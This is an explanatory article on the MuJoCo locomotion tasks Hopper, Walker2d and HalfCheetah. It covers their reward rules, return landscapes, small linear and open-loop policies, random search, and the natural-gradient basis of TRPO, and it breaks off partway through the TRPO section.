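# MuJoCo locomotion tasks (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah) as test environments for optimisation geometry, and their limits

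## What are Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and what is optimisation geometry?

Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah are three simulated robots, each a flat jointed figure that a program must learn to move forward. They are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In these tasks, the actions are torques at the joints, and the reward depends mostly on forward speed. Researchers have compared algorithms on them for about a decade. Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMind Control Suite*, called the collection that contains them "the de-facto benchmark" for learning with continuous actions.

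The same tasks are also used to study optimisation geometry. An agent's behaviour depends on the parameters of a neural network, often several thousand numbers, and each setting of those numbers earns some average total reward. Plotting that total as height above the space of parameters gives a landscape, with slopes that a training algorithm climbs and sometimes drops that it falls off. Optimisation geometry means the shape of this landscape, together with the measure of distance between agents. Training moves in steps, and the shape determines how long a step can be before it makes the agent worse.

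### The engine and the three bodies

MuJoCo, short for Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact, is a physics engine that uses a figure's current pose and speed and the torques at its joints to compute its pose and speed a moment later. Todorov, Erez and Tassa (2012) introduced it for model-based control, where a controller plans with a model of the body it moves.

MuJoCo is designed to avoid a trade-off in older simulators, which Google DeepMind's *Overview* of the engine describes. Robotics simulators stored a figure as a list of joint angles, so the limbs could never drift apart, but they either left out contact with the ground or modelled it with springs and dampers that require very small time steps. Game engines found contact forces by solving an optimisation problem, but many stored each limb separately and had to enforce the joints numerically, which made complicated figures inaccurate and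 unstable. MuJoCo uses joint angles and also solves for the contact forces. Its contact problem is convex, so the solver cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, and it allows soft contacts. Todorov's group smoothed contacts in this way partly to make control problems easier to optimise, according to the University of Washington's *Modeling and Simulation of Multi-Joint Dynamics with Contact*. DeepMind acquired MuJoCo in October 2021, made it free, and released the source code in May 2022.

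All three figures move in a vertical plane, so they can travel, rise, sink and pitch forwards or backwards, but cannot topple sideways. Hopper is the simplest, with a single leg. Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, a page in the documentation of the task library Gymnasium, lists a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot, with a motor at each of the three hinges between them. Walker2d adds a second leg, for a total of seven parts and six hinges, according to Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*. HalfCheetah looks like a running cat seen from the side, with one front leg and one back leg. Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* lists nine parts and eight joints, of which the agent drives six, at the thigh, shin and foot of each leg.

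The table gives the default settings of the current versions (v5). In the reward formulas, v is forward velocity in metres per second and ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared torque commands. Each command lies between −1 and 1.

| | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joints the agent drives (action size) | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Observation size | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Time between actions | 0.008 s | 0.008 s | 0.05 s |
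| Longest episode | 1,000 steps (8 s) | 1,000 steps (8 s) | 1,000 steps (50 s) |
| Reward per step | 1 + v − 0.001‖a‖² | 1 + v − 0.001‖a‖² | v − 0.1‖a‖² |
| Early termination | Torso height not above 0.7 m, torso angle not within ±0.2 rad, or another monitored state value not within ±100 | Torso height outside 0.8–2.0 m, torso angle beyond ±1 rad, or a state value no longer finite | Never |

An observation contains the body's height and pitch, the joint angles, the velocities of all these, and the forward velocity. By default, it leaves out the horizontal position. At the start of each episode, the simulator adds random noise to the initial positions and velocities, with a scale of 0.005 for Hopper and Walker2d and 0.1 for HalfCheetah.

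The last row of the table shows the most important difference, which is that HalfCheetah's episodes never end early. If it lands on its back at step 100, it can thrash there for the remaining 900 steps. Hopper's episode ends once its torso tilts by about 11 degrees, and Walker2d's ends at about 57 degrees. Hopper and Walker2d also get a survival bonus, the constant 1 in their rewards, which HalfCheetah lacks. The penalty for effort differs too. At full torque, Hopper loses a negligible 0.003 per step, while HalfCheetah loses 0.6, which cancels the reward for running at 0.6 m/s.

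Falling and reaching the time limit of 1,000 steps both stop the episode, but a learning algorithm should treat them differently. No further reward is possible after a fall, whereas at the time limit the algorithm should estimate future reward as if the figure had kept going.

### What a score means

A small calculation for Hopper shows how these rules turn movement into points. It leaves out the control cost, which cannot exceed 3 points over a whole episode.

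- A hopper that stands still for 1,000 steps earns 1,000 × (1 + 0) = 1,000.
- A hopper that moves at 2 m/s for 1,000 steps earns 1,000 × (1 + 2) = 3,000, and covers 16 metres.
- A hopper that moves at 1 m/s and falls after 100 steps earns 100 × (1 + 1) = 200, and covers 80 centimetres.

So a hopper that stands still scores five times as much as one that makes a promising but clumsy start. A hopper moving at 2 m/s has to stay up for more than 333 steps to outscore one that never moves. If a small change to a good 2 m/s gait makes the hopper fall at step 100, its score drops from 3,000 to 300.

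On HalfCheetah, by contrast, standing still earns nothing and a steady 2 m/s earns 2,000. A figure that stumbles at step 100 earns less while it is slowed down, but if it recovers, it can still earn reward in the remaining 900 steps.

### Where the tasks came from

Hopper's ancestor was a simulated one-legged robot that hopped by planning, without any learning. Erez, Tassa and Todorov described it in 2011 in *Infinite-Horizon Model Predictive Control for Periodic Tasks with Contacts*. A computer repeatedly used a model of the body to optimise the next few movements, carried out the beginning of the plan, and planned again. The robot had three segments and two joints, one fewer of each than the present Hopper. The cost function penalised departures from a speed of 1 m/s and a height of about 1 m, with a small penalty for effort, so the aim was to hold a steady pace rather than to go as fast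 as possible. When they threw the robot to the ground, it got up and resumed hopping, whereas Gymnasium's default rules would have ended the episode well before it got up.

According to the Farama Foundation, HalfCheetah is based on Paweł Wawrzyński's 2009 paper "A Cat-Like Robot Real-Time Learning to Run". Researchers later applied learning algorithms to a wider range of bodies. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) used one algorithm with the same settings to solve more than 20 simulated physics tasks.

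Two collections of tasks followed in 2016. In *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016) complained that the field had no commonly adopted benchmark and released 31 tasks as rllab, including tasks for all three of these bodies. In *OpenAI Gym*, Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016) introduced a growing set of tasks with a common interface and a website where users could post scores. Gym became the standard, and *Gymnasium* (2024) presents its updated and maintained version.

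The tasks changed between versions but kept their names. In rllab, Hopper had 20 observations instead of 11, and Walker had no survival bonus, so lunging forward and falling could earn more than standing still. Duan and colleagues saw one simple algorithm learn to do this. The DeepMind Control Suite, the other widely used collection, differs more. Its Hopper has four controls, and its rewards for all three bodies lie between 0 and 1 per step. Its Cheetah earns 0.1 per step for each metre per second of speed, up to 10 m/s, and none of these tasks ends early. A score of 900 on "Hopper" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version was used, and these differences can also change which algorithm performs best.

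### Policies, returns and algorithms

Formally, each of these tasks is a Markov decision process, which Duan and colleagues define by seven items: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward function, a distribution of starting states, a discount factor γ and a time horizon T. In Hopper, the state is the figure's pose and velocity, MuJoCo computes the transitions, and T is 1,000 steps.

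A policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action. It is usually a neural network with parameters θ. Duan and colleagues used one with three hidden layers of 100, 50 and 25 units. The network outputs an average value for each torque, and the agent draws the actual torque from a bell curve around that average, which lets it try new actions. With Hopper's 11 observations and 3 torques, a network of this shape has about 7,600 parameters.

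The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode. During training, most algorithms discount a reward t steps ahead by multiplying it by γ^t. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. Published scores normally leave the discount out. The value function gives the return an agent can expect from a given state under its current policy. It is high in the middle of a good stride and low when the torso has begun to tip.

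The policy gradient is the direction in parameter space in which the expected return rises fastest. An algorithm does not need to differentiate the physics to find it. The oldest method in the rllab benchmark, REINFORCE, runs N episodes of T steps and computes

gradient ≈ (1/NT) × Σ ∇ log π(a|s) × (R − b)

where the sum runs over every step of every episode. The term ∇ log π(a|s) is the change in parameters that would make the action a more likely in state s. R is the discounted reward that followed the action, and b is a baseline, roughly what one would have expected anyway. Actions that turned out better than expected become more likely and the others less so. The estimate rests on a limited number of episodes, and it is noisy.

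Five algorithms recur in work on these tasks:

- TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) maximises a stand-in for the return, the surrogate objective, while it limits how far one update may shift the policy's action probabilities.
- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) pursues the same end more cheaply, by removing the incentive to change the probability of an action beyond a set ratio.
- A2C (advantage actor-critic) takes plain policy-gradient steps and uses a learned value function as the baseline.
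- TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) learns from stored past experience, with two estimates of how good an action is, and trusts the lower one.
- SAC (soft actor-critic) also learns from stored experience and adds a reward for keeping the actions varied.

TD3 is based on DDPG, which Lillicrap and colleagues introduced. TRPO, PPO and A2C discard their data after each round of updates and collect more with the new policy.

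### The return landscape, with two parameters

The return landscape is the mapping from policy parameters to expected return. Nobody can draw it in 7,600 dimensions, so suppose that a hopper's policy had only two parameters: x, which sets how hard it pushes off, and y, which sets how far it leans. Both measure the distance from their best setting. Suppose also that near the best policy the return is

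J(x, y) = 3,000 − 50x² − 5,000y².

The gradient is the pair of slopes along the two parameters, here (−100x, −10,000y). At x = 1, y = 0.1, the return is 2,900 and the gradient is (−100, −1,000). Lowering either parameter slightly would raise the return, which is ten times as sensitive to y as to x at this point.

Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes. The Hessian is the table of these rates, with one entry for each pair of parameters. In this example, the entries are −100 for x, −10,000 for y, and zero for the mixed pairs, because x does not affect the slope along y. The landscape is a long narrow ridge that curves a hundred times more sharply across its width (y) than along its length (x).

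Gradient ascent on this ridge multiplies the gradient by a step size and adds the result to the parameters. With a step size of 0.0001, y reaches its best value in one step, while x only moves from 1 to 0.99. A larger step size would move x faster, but with 0.0003, y goes from 0.1 to −0.2 and the return falls to about 2,750. The next step takes y to 0.4 and the return to about 2,160. Each step doubles the error in y, even though it follows the correct gradient. The sharpest curvature limits the step size, which for this ridge must stay below 0.0002.

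One more change makes the example resemble Hopper. Suppose the figure leans too far and falls whenever y lies beyond 0.3 in either direction, so that the return there is 200. The second of those large steps then gives a return of 200 instead of 2,160. The gradient and the Hessian at the starting point don't change, because they depend only on returns very close to that point. Finding the drop requires evaluating policies some distance away, which is one reason much of the empirical work on return landscapes perturbs policies and reruns them. Another reason is that the Hessian of a 7,600-parameter policy has about 58 million entries, each of which an experimenter would have to estimate from noisy episodes.

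Perturbation is also the usual way to measure flatness, the property that the return changes little when the parameters move slightly. The result depends a good deal on how the measurement is done. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) reports how far a policy can be perturbed before half of 64 altered copies stop solving the task. Its tests used simple control problems and small grid worlds, not MuJoCo. Policies from evolution strategies, a method that searches by random perturbation, tolerated larger changes than PPO's policies. But how many times larger ranged from 2.2 to 5.7 when the researchers applied other thresholds to the same curves, so it is safer to call these policies flatter than to cite a particular ratio.

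The other part of optimisation geometry is how to measure the distance between policies. Parameter distance can be misleading because equal changes in the parameters can have very different effects on behaviour. If a policy samples torques with a standard deviation of 1, shifting the mean by 0.1 barely changes its behaviour. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the same shift means that nearly every torque the policy chooses is one it would hardly ever have chosen before. Trust-region methods such as TRPO therefore measure the change in action probabilities.

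### Three claims that share the word "generalisation"

Papers on these tasks use "generalisation" for at least three different things, and evidence for one often passes as evidence for another.

One claim is that a single policy, or any other finished controller, copes when conditions change. Erez and colleagues tested this for their planner by lengthening the hopper's top segment from 50 to 80 centimetres without updating the planner's model of the body. The robot kept hopping. Similar tests of trained policies change the masses or friction, or push the robot.

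Another claim is that an algorithm that beats its rivals on one task will beat them on others. This claim doesn't depend on the robustness of any one policy, because a new policy is trained for each task. In the rllab results, the ranking of algorithms differed even among these three bodies. DDPG had the highest average return of eight algorithms on Half-Cheetah, about 2,150 against 1,910 for TRPO, though its five runs varied so much that the lead is uncertain. On Walker it came fourth, with about 320 against TRPO's 1,350, and on Hopper it came fifth, with 267 against 1,183. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, found that rankings can fail to carry over even between two versions of Hopper. They stated that they were not testing whether a trained policy transfers.

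The remaining claim, about geometry, is that a feature of the return landscape on one task also exists on others. For example, someone might show that small random changes to a trained Hopper policy sometimes remove 90% of its return, and conclude that policy landscapes have cliffs. That could be true of Hopper and false of HalfCheetah, because the termination rule alone can cut the return from 3,000 to 300, and HalfCheetah has no termination rule. Testing the claim requires measuring the landscape on each task. A stable ranking of algorithms is not enough, since PPO could rank first on both tasks for unrelated reasons. Showing that a policy still performs well when friction changes is not enough either, because this changes the task and not the policy's parameters.

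## Why are these tasks convenient for studying optimisation, and how hard are they?

To measure a return landscape, an experimenter runs many slightly different policies and records the return of each. On Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, each run takes little compute, and the experimenter can control nearly all of the randomness. The tasks also need only very small policies, which makes measurement easier but a high score less impressive.

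### What makes the landscape measurable

The simulation runs far faster than real time. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, trained a simple controller on HalfCheetah for one million steps in two minutes, using a single copy of the task on a CPU. That is about 8,300 steps per second, or nearly 14 hours of simulated running in two minutes.

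MuJoCo adds no randomness during an episode. Returns vary because the starting state is noisy and the policy samples its torques from a normal distribution. If an experimenter fixes the starting state and turns off the sampling, the same policy parameters give the same return every time, at least on the same machine with the same software. The simulator can also restore a saved pose and velocity exactly, so an experimenter can restart from the same point in a stride repeatedly and try a different torque each time, which is impossible with a physical robot.

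The policy's noise is easy to adjust. In the networks that Duan and colleagues trained with most of their algorithms, the width of the bell curve is one number per joint and does not depend on the state. Three numbers therefore set a Hopper policy's randomness, and an experimenter can shrink them together or set them to zero without changing the rest of the network. *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues, 2017) reports that its simplest Hopper policy averaged 3,466 with the noise and 3,651 without it. A landscape plotted with the noise on therefore differs slightly from one plotted with it off.

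Reward also arrives at every step, so a small change in the gait shows up in the return. Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022), in *Cliff Diving*, plotted landscapes for 27 tasks, including Atari games with rare rewards. Some of those landscapes had large flat regions, where nearby policies all scored the same. In three of the games, the spread of returns at a point was often larger than their average. The researchers ran one or two million steps per point on the rare-reward games to limit the error.

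For the other tasks, including these three, they ran at least 200,000 steps per point, which is 200 full-length episodes, or more if the figure falls early. They used a million steps for each estimate of the policy gradient. A plot with a 31 by 31 grid of points, a plausible size, would need about 192 million steps, or a little over six hours at the speed of Raffin's controller.

Cutting the number of episodes is risky because the standard error of an average return is inversely proportional to the square root of that number. If a policy's returns have a standard deviation of 500, the average of 200 episodes has a standard error of about 35, and the average of 10 has one of about 160. *Learning Task-Agnostic Action Spaces for Movement Optimization* (2020) used 10 episodes per point for plots that included a walking half-cheetah. That is enough to find a broad hill, but if returns vary this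 much, a bump of 100 points could be noise. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) found that the landscape looked fairly smooth when estimated from many samples, and jagged when estimated from as few as training algorithms typically use.

Because simulation takes little compute, researchers can also repeat a plot under different conditions. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) covers all three tasks, with several algorithms and episodes of 1 to 20 seconds. Sullivan and colleagues trained 18 separate agents on HalfCheetah and plotted the landscape around each.

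Parallel simulators have cut the waiting time. According to *A Review of Nine Physics Engines for Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024), most simulators run the physics on a CPU and the learning on an accelerator such as a graphics chip, whereas Google's Brax engine runs both on one accelerator and so avoids the delay of passing data between chips. *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning* (2026) describes Brax as optimised for massively parallel simulation. MJX is a version of MuJoCo for the same kind of hardware. The steps within an episode must still run in order, but the 961 policies on the grid are independent of each other, as are the 200 episodes of each policy, so 4,096 parallel copies can run all 192,200 episodes in 47 rounds.

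Brax is also differentiable, so an algorithm can calculate how the return responds to a torque by working backwards through the physics instead of estimating it from samples. Because Brax's bodies are similar but not identical to MuJoCo's, a landscape measured in Brax may differ from that of the corresponding MuJoCo task.

### How locomotion became the standard comparison

Duan and colleagues wanted to give continuous control a shared benchmark, as image collections such as ImageNet had done for computer vision. They released implementations of the algorithms along with their 31 tasks, so researchers could compare a new method with TRPO without reimplementing it. They ran every algorithm with the same five seeds (a seed is the number that fixes the random choices of one training run) and searched systematically for good settings for most of the algorithms.

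The tasks were not equally useful for telling algorithms apart. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, five of the eight algorithms scored between 4,600 and 4,900. Four harder tasks required a simulated swimmer or ant to collect food or get through a maze, and there no algorithm averaged above zero. On Hopper, the averages ran from 20 to 1,183. A comparison needs tasks that are neither trivial nor hopeless, and this probably helped the locomotion tasks outlive the rest of the collection. (These figures are averages over the whole of training, clumsy beginnings included, so they are much lower than the final scores below.)

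Gym's versions of the tasks soon became the most widely used. By 2017, Rajeswaran and colleagues wrote that recent work tested algorithms "either exclusively or primarily" on Gym's continuous control tasks. In 2018, Tassa and colleagues called those tasks the de facto benchmark and cited two papers in support, including the paper by Duan and colleagues.

Gymnasium's locomotion tasks evidently remained in ordinary use in 2025 and 2026, though the evidence is indirect. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) write that reinforcement learning research still relies mostly on simulation. They built a physical version of Gymnasium's Ant, a four-legged relative of these tasks that they describe as commonly used. *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests its methods on a pendulum and two MuJoCo tasks. Neither source counts the papers that use Hopper, Walker2d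 or HalfCheetah, so their share could have fallen a good deal.

### Linear policies

A linear policy is a network with no hidden layers. It computes each torque by multiplying every observation by a weight, then summing the results and a constant offset. Hopper has 11 observations and 3 torques, so its linear policy has 33 weights and 3 offsets, or 36 parameters, compared with about 7,600 in the network of Duan and colleagues. Linear policies for Walker2d and HalfCheetah each have 108 parameters.

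Rajeswaran and colleagues trained linear policies with the natural policy gradient, which, like TRPO, measures the size of a step by the change in action probabilities. They also trained slightly richer radial-basis (RBF) policies, which pass the observations through a layer of sine functions with random, fixed settings and then through a linear layer. Training adjusts only the linear layer. The table compares these policies' final scores, measured with the noise switched off, to the scores that OpenAI's Gym website listed in February 2017 for neural networks trained with TRPO.

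| Task | Linear | RBF | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,810 | 3,668 |
| Walker2d | 5,234 | 5,867 | 5,594 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,149 | 6,620 | 4,800 |

The RBF policy beat the network on all three tasks. The linear policy practically matched the network on Hopper but did less well on the other two. On HalfCheetah, its score was 14 per cent lower than the network's, and it needed about 11,250 episodes to reach 3,430 points, against 4,250 for the network. On Walker2d, it needed 36,840 episodes to reach 4,390 points, against 14,250. The computation was much lighter, though, and Rajeswaran and colleagues report that training was almost 20 times faster. They also found that policies trained in the standard way performed badly when the robot was pushed or started in an unfamiliar pose.

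### Random search

The natural policy gradient is a close relative of TRPO, so that experiment simplified the policy and kept a sophisticated algorithm. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, simplified both. Their method, augmented random search (ARS), starts with all weights at zero and repeats four steps:

1. Draw N random changes δ to the table of weights M.
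2. For each change, run one episode with the weights M + νδ and one with M − νδ, where ν is a small number. Call the two returns r₊ and r₋.
3. Keep the b changes that produced the best episodes.
4. Update the weights: M ← M + (α / bσ) × Σ (r₊ − r₋) δ, where α is a step size and σ is the standard deviation of the returns kept in this round.

If adding δ gave a higher return than subtracting it, the weights move in the direction of δ, and otherwise they move in the opposite direction. The search uses no value function and adds no noise to the actions. The policy has no trained offsets, so for Hopper the search covers only 33 numbers.

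With one million training steps and three seeds, ARS reached 3,047 on Hopper, against roughly 2,300 for PPO and 2,000 for TRPO. On HalfCheetah it reached 2,345, against about 1,900 for PPO. Mania and colleagues read the PPO and TRPO scores off published graphs. *Exploration in Action Space* (2020) explains such results by the number of dimensions each method searches. In its example, an algorithm that experiments with actions searches 6,000 dimensions, while one that experiments with parameters searches 17. A full Hopper episode involves 3,000 separate torques, against 33 policy weights.

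The size of the policy probably matters too. Duan and colleagues had tried two gradient-free search methods on neural networks with thousands of parameters, and their scores on Hopper averaged only 63 and 20 over training. These averages are not final scores, but the gap is very wide.

One refinement in ARS is to normalise each observation by subtracting its running average and dividing by its standard deviation. The division rescales the axes of parameter space so that a random change of a given size has a similar effect along each axis, but it does not make the policy more expressive. On Hopper, this normalisation cut the number of episodes needed to reach 3,120 points from about 89,500 to about 3,000. Rescaling would also help with the narrow ridge in the two-parameter example, because with better-chosen units for x and y, one step size would suit both.

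ARS fell short in three ways.

- On Walker2d, it had reached only 894 after a million steps, when PPO had about 3,500. After five million it reached 4,205, more than SAC's 3,500 or so, but when Mania and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 seeds, only 20 per cent of the Walker2d runs succeeded.
- On HalfCheetah, it reached 5,024 after ten million steps, while SAC reached about 11,500.
- On tasks with a survival bonus, it tended to find policies that stood still for 1,000 steps. Mania and colleagues therefore removed the bonus during training and restored it for the final evaluation.

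That last change affects the comparison because it gave ARS an easier landscape to search than the rival algorithms, which trained with the bonus. The bonus probably makes standing still a local maximum on Hopper, since clumsy first hops score far less.

### Sine waves and full torque

Raffin and colleagues went further and removed the observations from the policy. In their controller, each joint follows a wave, with the target angle

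q(t) = a × sin(θ(t) + φ) + b

where a is the size of the swing, φ its timing relative to the other joints, and b its midpoint. The phase θ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is negative, and all joints share these two speeds. For Hopper, Raffin and colleagues fixed b at zero and one of the timings at zero, which leaves three swing sizes, two timings and two speeds, or seven numbers to optimise.

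The controller uses some feedback, because a standard low-level component reads each joint's current angle and speed to turn the target angle into a torque. But no part of the controller uses the torso's height or tilt, so it cannot detect that the body is about to fall.

Raffin and colleagues ran each method for one million steps on each of ten seeds, and also ran the waves for three times as many steps. The table gives average scores.

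| Task | Waves | Waves, 3× budget | ARS | DDPG | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,241 | 2,056 | 2,538 | 1,240 | 4,039 |
| Walker2d | 1,508 | 2,500 | 444 | 563 | 3,192 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,400 | 4,003 | 2,195 | 11,267 | 10,538 |

The table leaves out PPO because its published entries for Hopper and Walker2d are identical, including the error margins, which suggests a copying mistake.

Raffin and colleagues call the waves' performance respectable, which seems generous for Hopper. Standing still earns 1,000 points, so a hopper that stays up throughout and scores 1,241 is moving at about 0.24 m/s. By the same calculation, SAC's hopper moves at about 3 m/s. The HalfCheetah result is more impressive because all of its 2,400 points have to come from running. Even so, HalfCheetah hardly needs the full controller. It still scored 2,221 when Raffin and colleagues made all the joints swing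 in time with each other at a single speed, while Hopper dropped from 1,241 to 929.

A controller that scores lower in simulation can still work better on a real robot. Raffin and colleagues trained the waves and SAC to run on a simulated four-legged robot, then transferred both to the real machine. In simulation, SAC ran at 0.81 m/s and the waves at 0.55 m/s. On the real robot, SAC moved at only 0.04 m/s because its commands were jerky, while the waves reached 0.36 m/s.

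In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021), Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues kept the observations and the neural network but allowed policies to choose only full torque in one direction or the other at each joint, known as bang-bang control. A body with six motors has 2⁶ = 64 possible actions under this restriction. They tested it with four algorithms, including PPO and SAC, on DeepMind Control Suite tasks including Cheetah Run and Walker Walk, but not Hopper. Over four seeds, the restricted policies generally performed about as well as the ordinary ones.

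Control theory offers an explanation. Suppose that a torque a, between −1 and 1, affects the body's motion in proportion to its size, and that the reward does not depend on the torque directly. Let m be the future reward gained per unit of torque at a given moment. The best torque maximises m × a. This is a straight line, so it peaks at an end of the interval, which is full torque forwards if m is positive and full torque backwards if m is negative. If the task also subtracts a penalty of ka² for effort, the best torque maximises m × a − ka², which peaks at a = m/(2k). Less than full torque is then best whenever m lies between −2k and 2k.

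On this reasoning, Gym's Hopper, with k = 0.001, should favour extreme torques almost everywhere, and HalfCheetah, with k = 0.1, should favour them somewhat less. A bang-bang HalfCheetah policy would lose 600 points per episode to control costs, which is small relative to a score of 10,000 but large relative to 2,000.

The experiments fit the theory. Seyde and colleagues found that ordinary policies, which were free to choose any torque, also mostly chose extreme ones, particularly on the walker. Policies restricted to extreme torques did worse on a pole-balancing task that penalises effort, because they could not apply the small torques that hold a pole steady. They also imitated a trained humanoid poorly.

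### Two readings of the small solutions

Small policies make geometry much easier to measure. Estimating the Hessian by perturbing two parameters at a time requires about four returns for each pair, or roughly 2,600 returns for a 36-parameter Hopper policy. At 200,000 steps per return and 8,300 steps per second, this takes about 17 hours without parallel hardware. The same procedure would take about 88 years for the 7,600-parameter network.

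The landscape depends on the policy's parameters as well as on the task. A complete Hessian for a linear policy does not cover the thousands of additional directions in a neural network's parameter space. Small policies are therefore most useful for checking a measurement method, or for testing whether a feature such as a cliff comes from the task. If a cliff appears with 36 parameters as well as with 7,600, the size of the network is not the cause.

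A good score on these tasks can also be read as weak evidence that the algorithm is good, especially on Hopper. A policy with 36 parameters can reach 3,600 points there, and a search over 33 weights has come close, averaging 3,306 after two million steps. When a new algorithm trains a deep network to 3,600 points, the score cannot show that the network or the algorithm's refinements were necessary. The algorithm might still deserve credit for getting there with less data, but Mania and colleagues point out that published figures for data use normally leave out the runs that researchers used for tuning. Their own figures leave these runs out too.

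On Walker2d, finding a good policy is harder than representing one. The best ARS run, picked from all the settings that Mania and colleagues tried, scored 11,389 with a linear policy, far more than the neural networks in these comparisons. Yet even with well-tuned settings, four runs in five failed. An algorithm that consistently reached even 5,000 would be more reliable than random search.

The strongest evidence for the sophisticated methods comes from HalfCheetah. None of the linear, RBF or wave policies scored above 6,722, even in the best of many runs, while SAC and DDPG both averaged more than 10,000 after a million steps in tests by Raffin and colleagues. The studies used different versions of the task, so the exact gap is uncertain, but it is too large to dismiss. The results of Seyde and colleagues suggest that the advantage does not come from fine control of the torques, since full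 torque in either direction was enough on the Control Suite's cheetah.

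## Do trust-region methods succeed because they respect the geometry of policies?

The usual explanation of why TRPO and PPO work is geometric. Both limit how much an update can change the agent's behaviour, because that change should be a better guide to whether a step is safe than the distance the parameters move. Experiments on these tasks give fairly good evidence that updates need some limit on their size. There is much weaker evidence that the limit has to be measured in action probabilities, or that PPO's scores come from the way it sets that limit.

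### Measuring a step by the change in behaviour

Equal parameter steps can change behaviour by very different amounts, as the earlier example of a shifted mean torque showed. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the size of the change. It averages, over actions a drawn from the old policy in state s,

log π_old(a|s) − log π_new(a|s).

The KL divergence between two policies is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means μ and μ + Δ, the log ratio of their densities at action a is [Δ² − 2Δ(a − μ)] / 2σ². The KL is the average of this ratio over actions drawn from the first distribution. Since a − μ averages zero, the KL is Δ²/2σ². Moving the mean by 0.1 therefore gives a KL of 0.005 when σ is 1, and 0.5, a hundred times as much, when σ is 0.1.

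A network with thousands of parameters has no such neat formula, but there is a good approximation for small steps. Let d be the change in the parameters. The KL is zero at d = 0 and never negative, so it has a minimum there, and its expansion has no constant or linear term. The first term left is quadratic:

KL ≈ ½ dᵀFd

F is the Fisher information matrix. Its entry for each pair of parameters is the product of the slopes of log π(a|s) with respect to those two parameters, averaged over the states the policy visits and the actions it takes. If the mean torque is the only parameter, F is 1/σ², which is 1 in the first case above and 100 in the second.

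The natural gradient is the direction that raises the return fastest for a given small KL. It equals F⁻¹g, where g is the ordinary policy gradient. If two joints have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and the return is equally sensitive to both means, the ordinary gradient moves both means equally, so 99 per cent of the KL comes from the second joint. The natural gradient moves the first mean 100 times as far as the second.

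Kakade (2002), in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, brought this idea to reinforcement learning, starting from the problem that an ordinary gradient step depends on the units of the weights. Suppose a programmer rewrites a weight in units ten times smaller, so that its value becomes ten times larger. The agent behaves the same, but the slope of the return along that weight becomes ten times smaller, and an ordinary gradient step covers only a hundredth of its former distance in the original units. The natural gradient avoids this because the Fisher matrix changes with the units too, and cancels the effect. On a one-dimensional control problem, Kakade found that the natural gradient reached a given level of performance about a thousand times faster than the ordinary one, and it also did far better at Tetris.

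Kakade pointed out that the Fisher matrix is not the Hessian of the return. It depends only on the policy and the choice of states to average over, not on rewards. A shift of 0.1 in a hopper's mean torque has the same KL whether the hopper is in the middle of a stride or about to tip over. In the earlier two-parameter example, the return fell to 200 once the lean passed 0.3, and no Fisher matrix would reveal that drop. A limit on KL can make such a drop less likely by keeping steps short, but it cannot show where the drop is.

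### TRPO

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, turned the natural gradient into an algorithm that trained neural networks to hop and walk. It needs a way to judge a new policy without running it, and uses the surrogate objective, the average over the old policy's data of

[π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)] × A(s, a).

The advantage A(s, a) measures how much better action a is than the old policy's average result in state s. The surrogate rises when the new policy makes actions with higher advantage more probable. It has the same slope as the true return at the old policy, but it becomes less accurate as the new policy moves away from the old one, because it does not account for the change in which states the policy visits. For example, a hopper that leans further forward will reach postures that are rare in the old data.

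"Trust Region Policy Optimization" proves that the new policy's return is at least the surrogate's estimate minus C times the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any state. C equals 4γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest advantage, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, C is 39,600 times the largest advantage. At a KL of 0.01, the bound subtracts 396 times the largest advantage, while the surrogate's estimated gain is at most 20 times it. The bound therefore cannot guarantee any improvement unless the KL is about 400 times smaller.

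Schulman and colleagues knew that the theoretical penalty would make steps very small, and replaced it with a fixed limit. TRPO maximises the surrogate objective subject to

average KL between the old and new policies ≤ δ,

with δ = 0.01 in their locomotion experiments. For a single joint, this allows the mean to move by about 0.14 standard deviations. Each update has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate the advantages.
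2. Compute the gradient g and solve Fx = g for the direction x. The conjugate gradient method does this using only products of F with vectors, so the computer never stores the 23 million entries of F for a 4,806-parameter hopper policy.
3. Scale x by √(2δ / xᵀFx), so that the quadratic approximation gives a KL of exactly δ.
4. Shorten the step until the surrogate really improves and the measured KL is within the limit.

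Without the last step, TRPO occasionally took large steps that ruined the policy.

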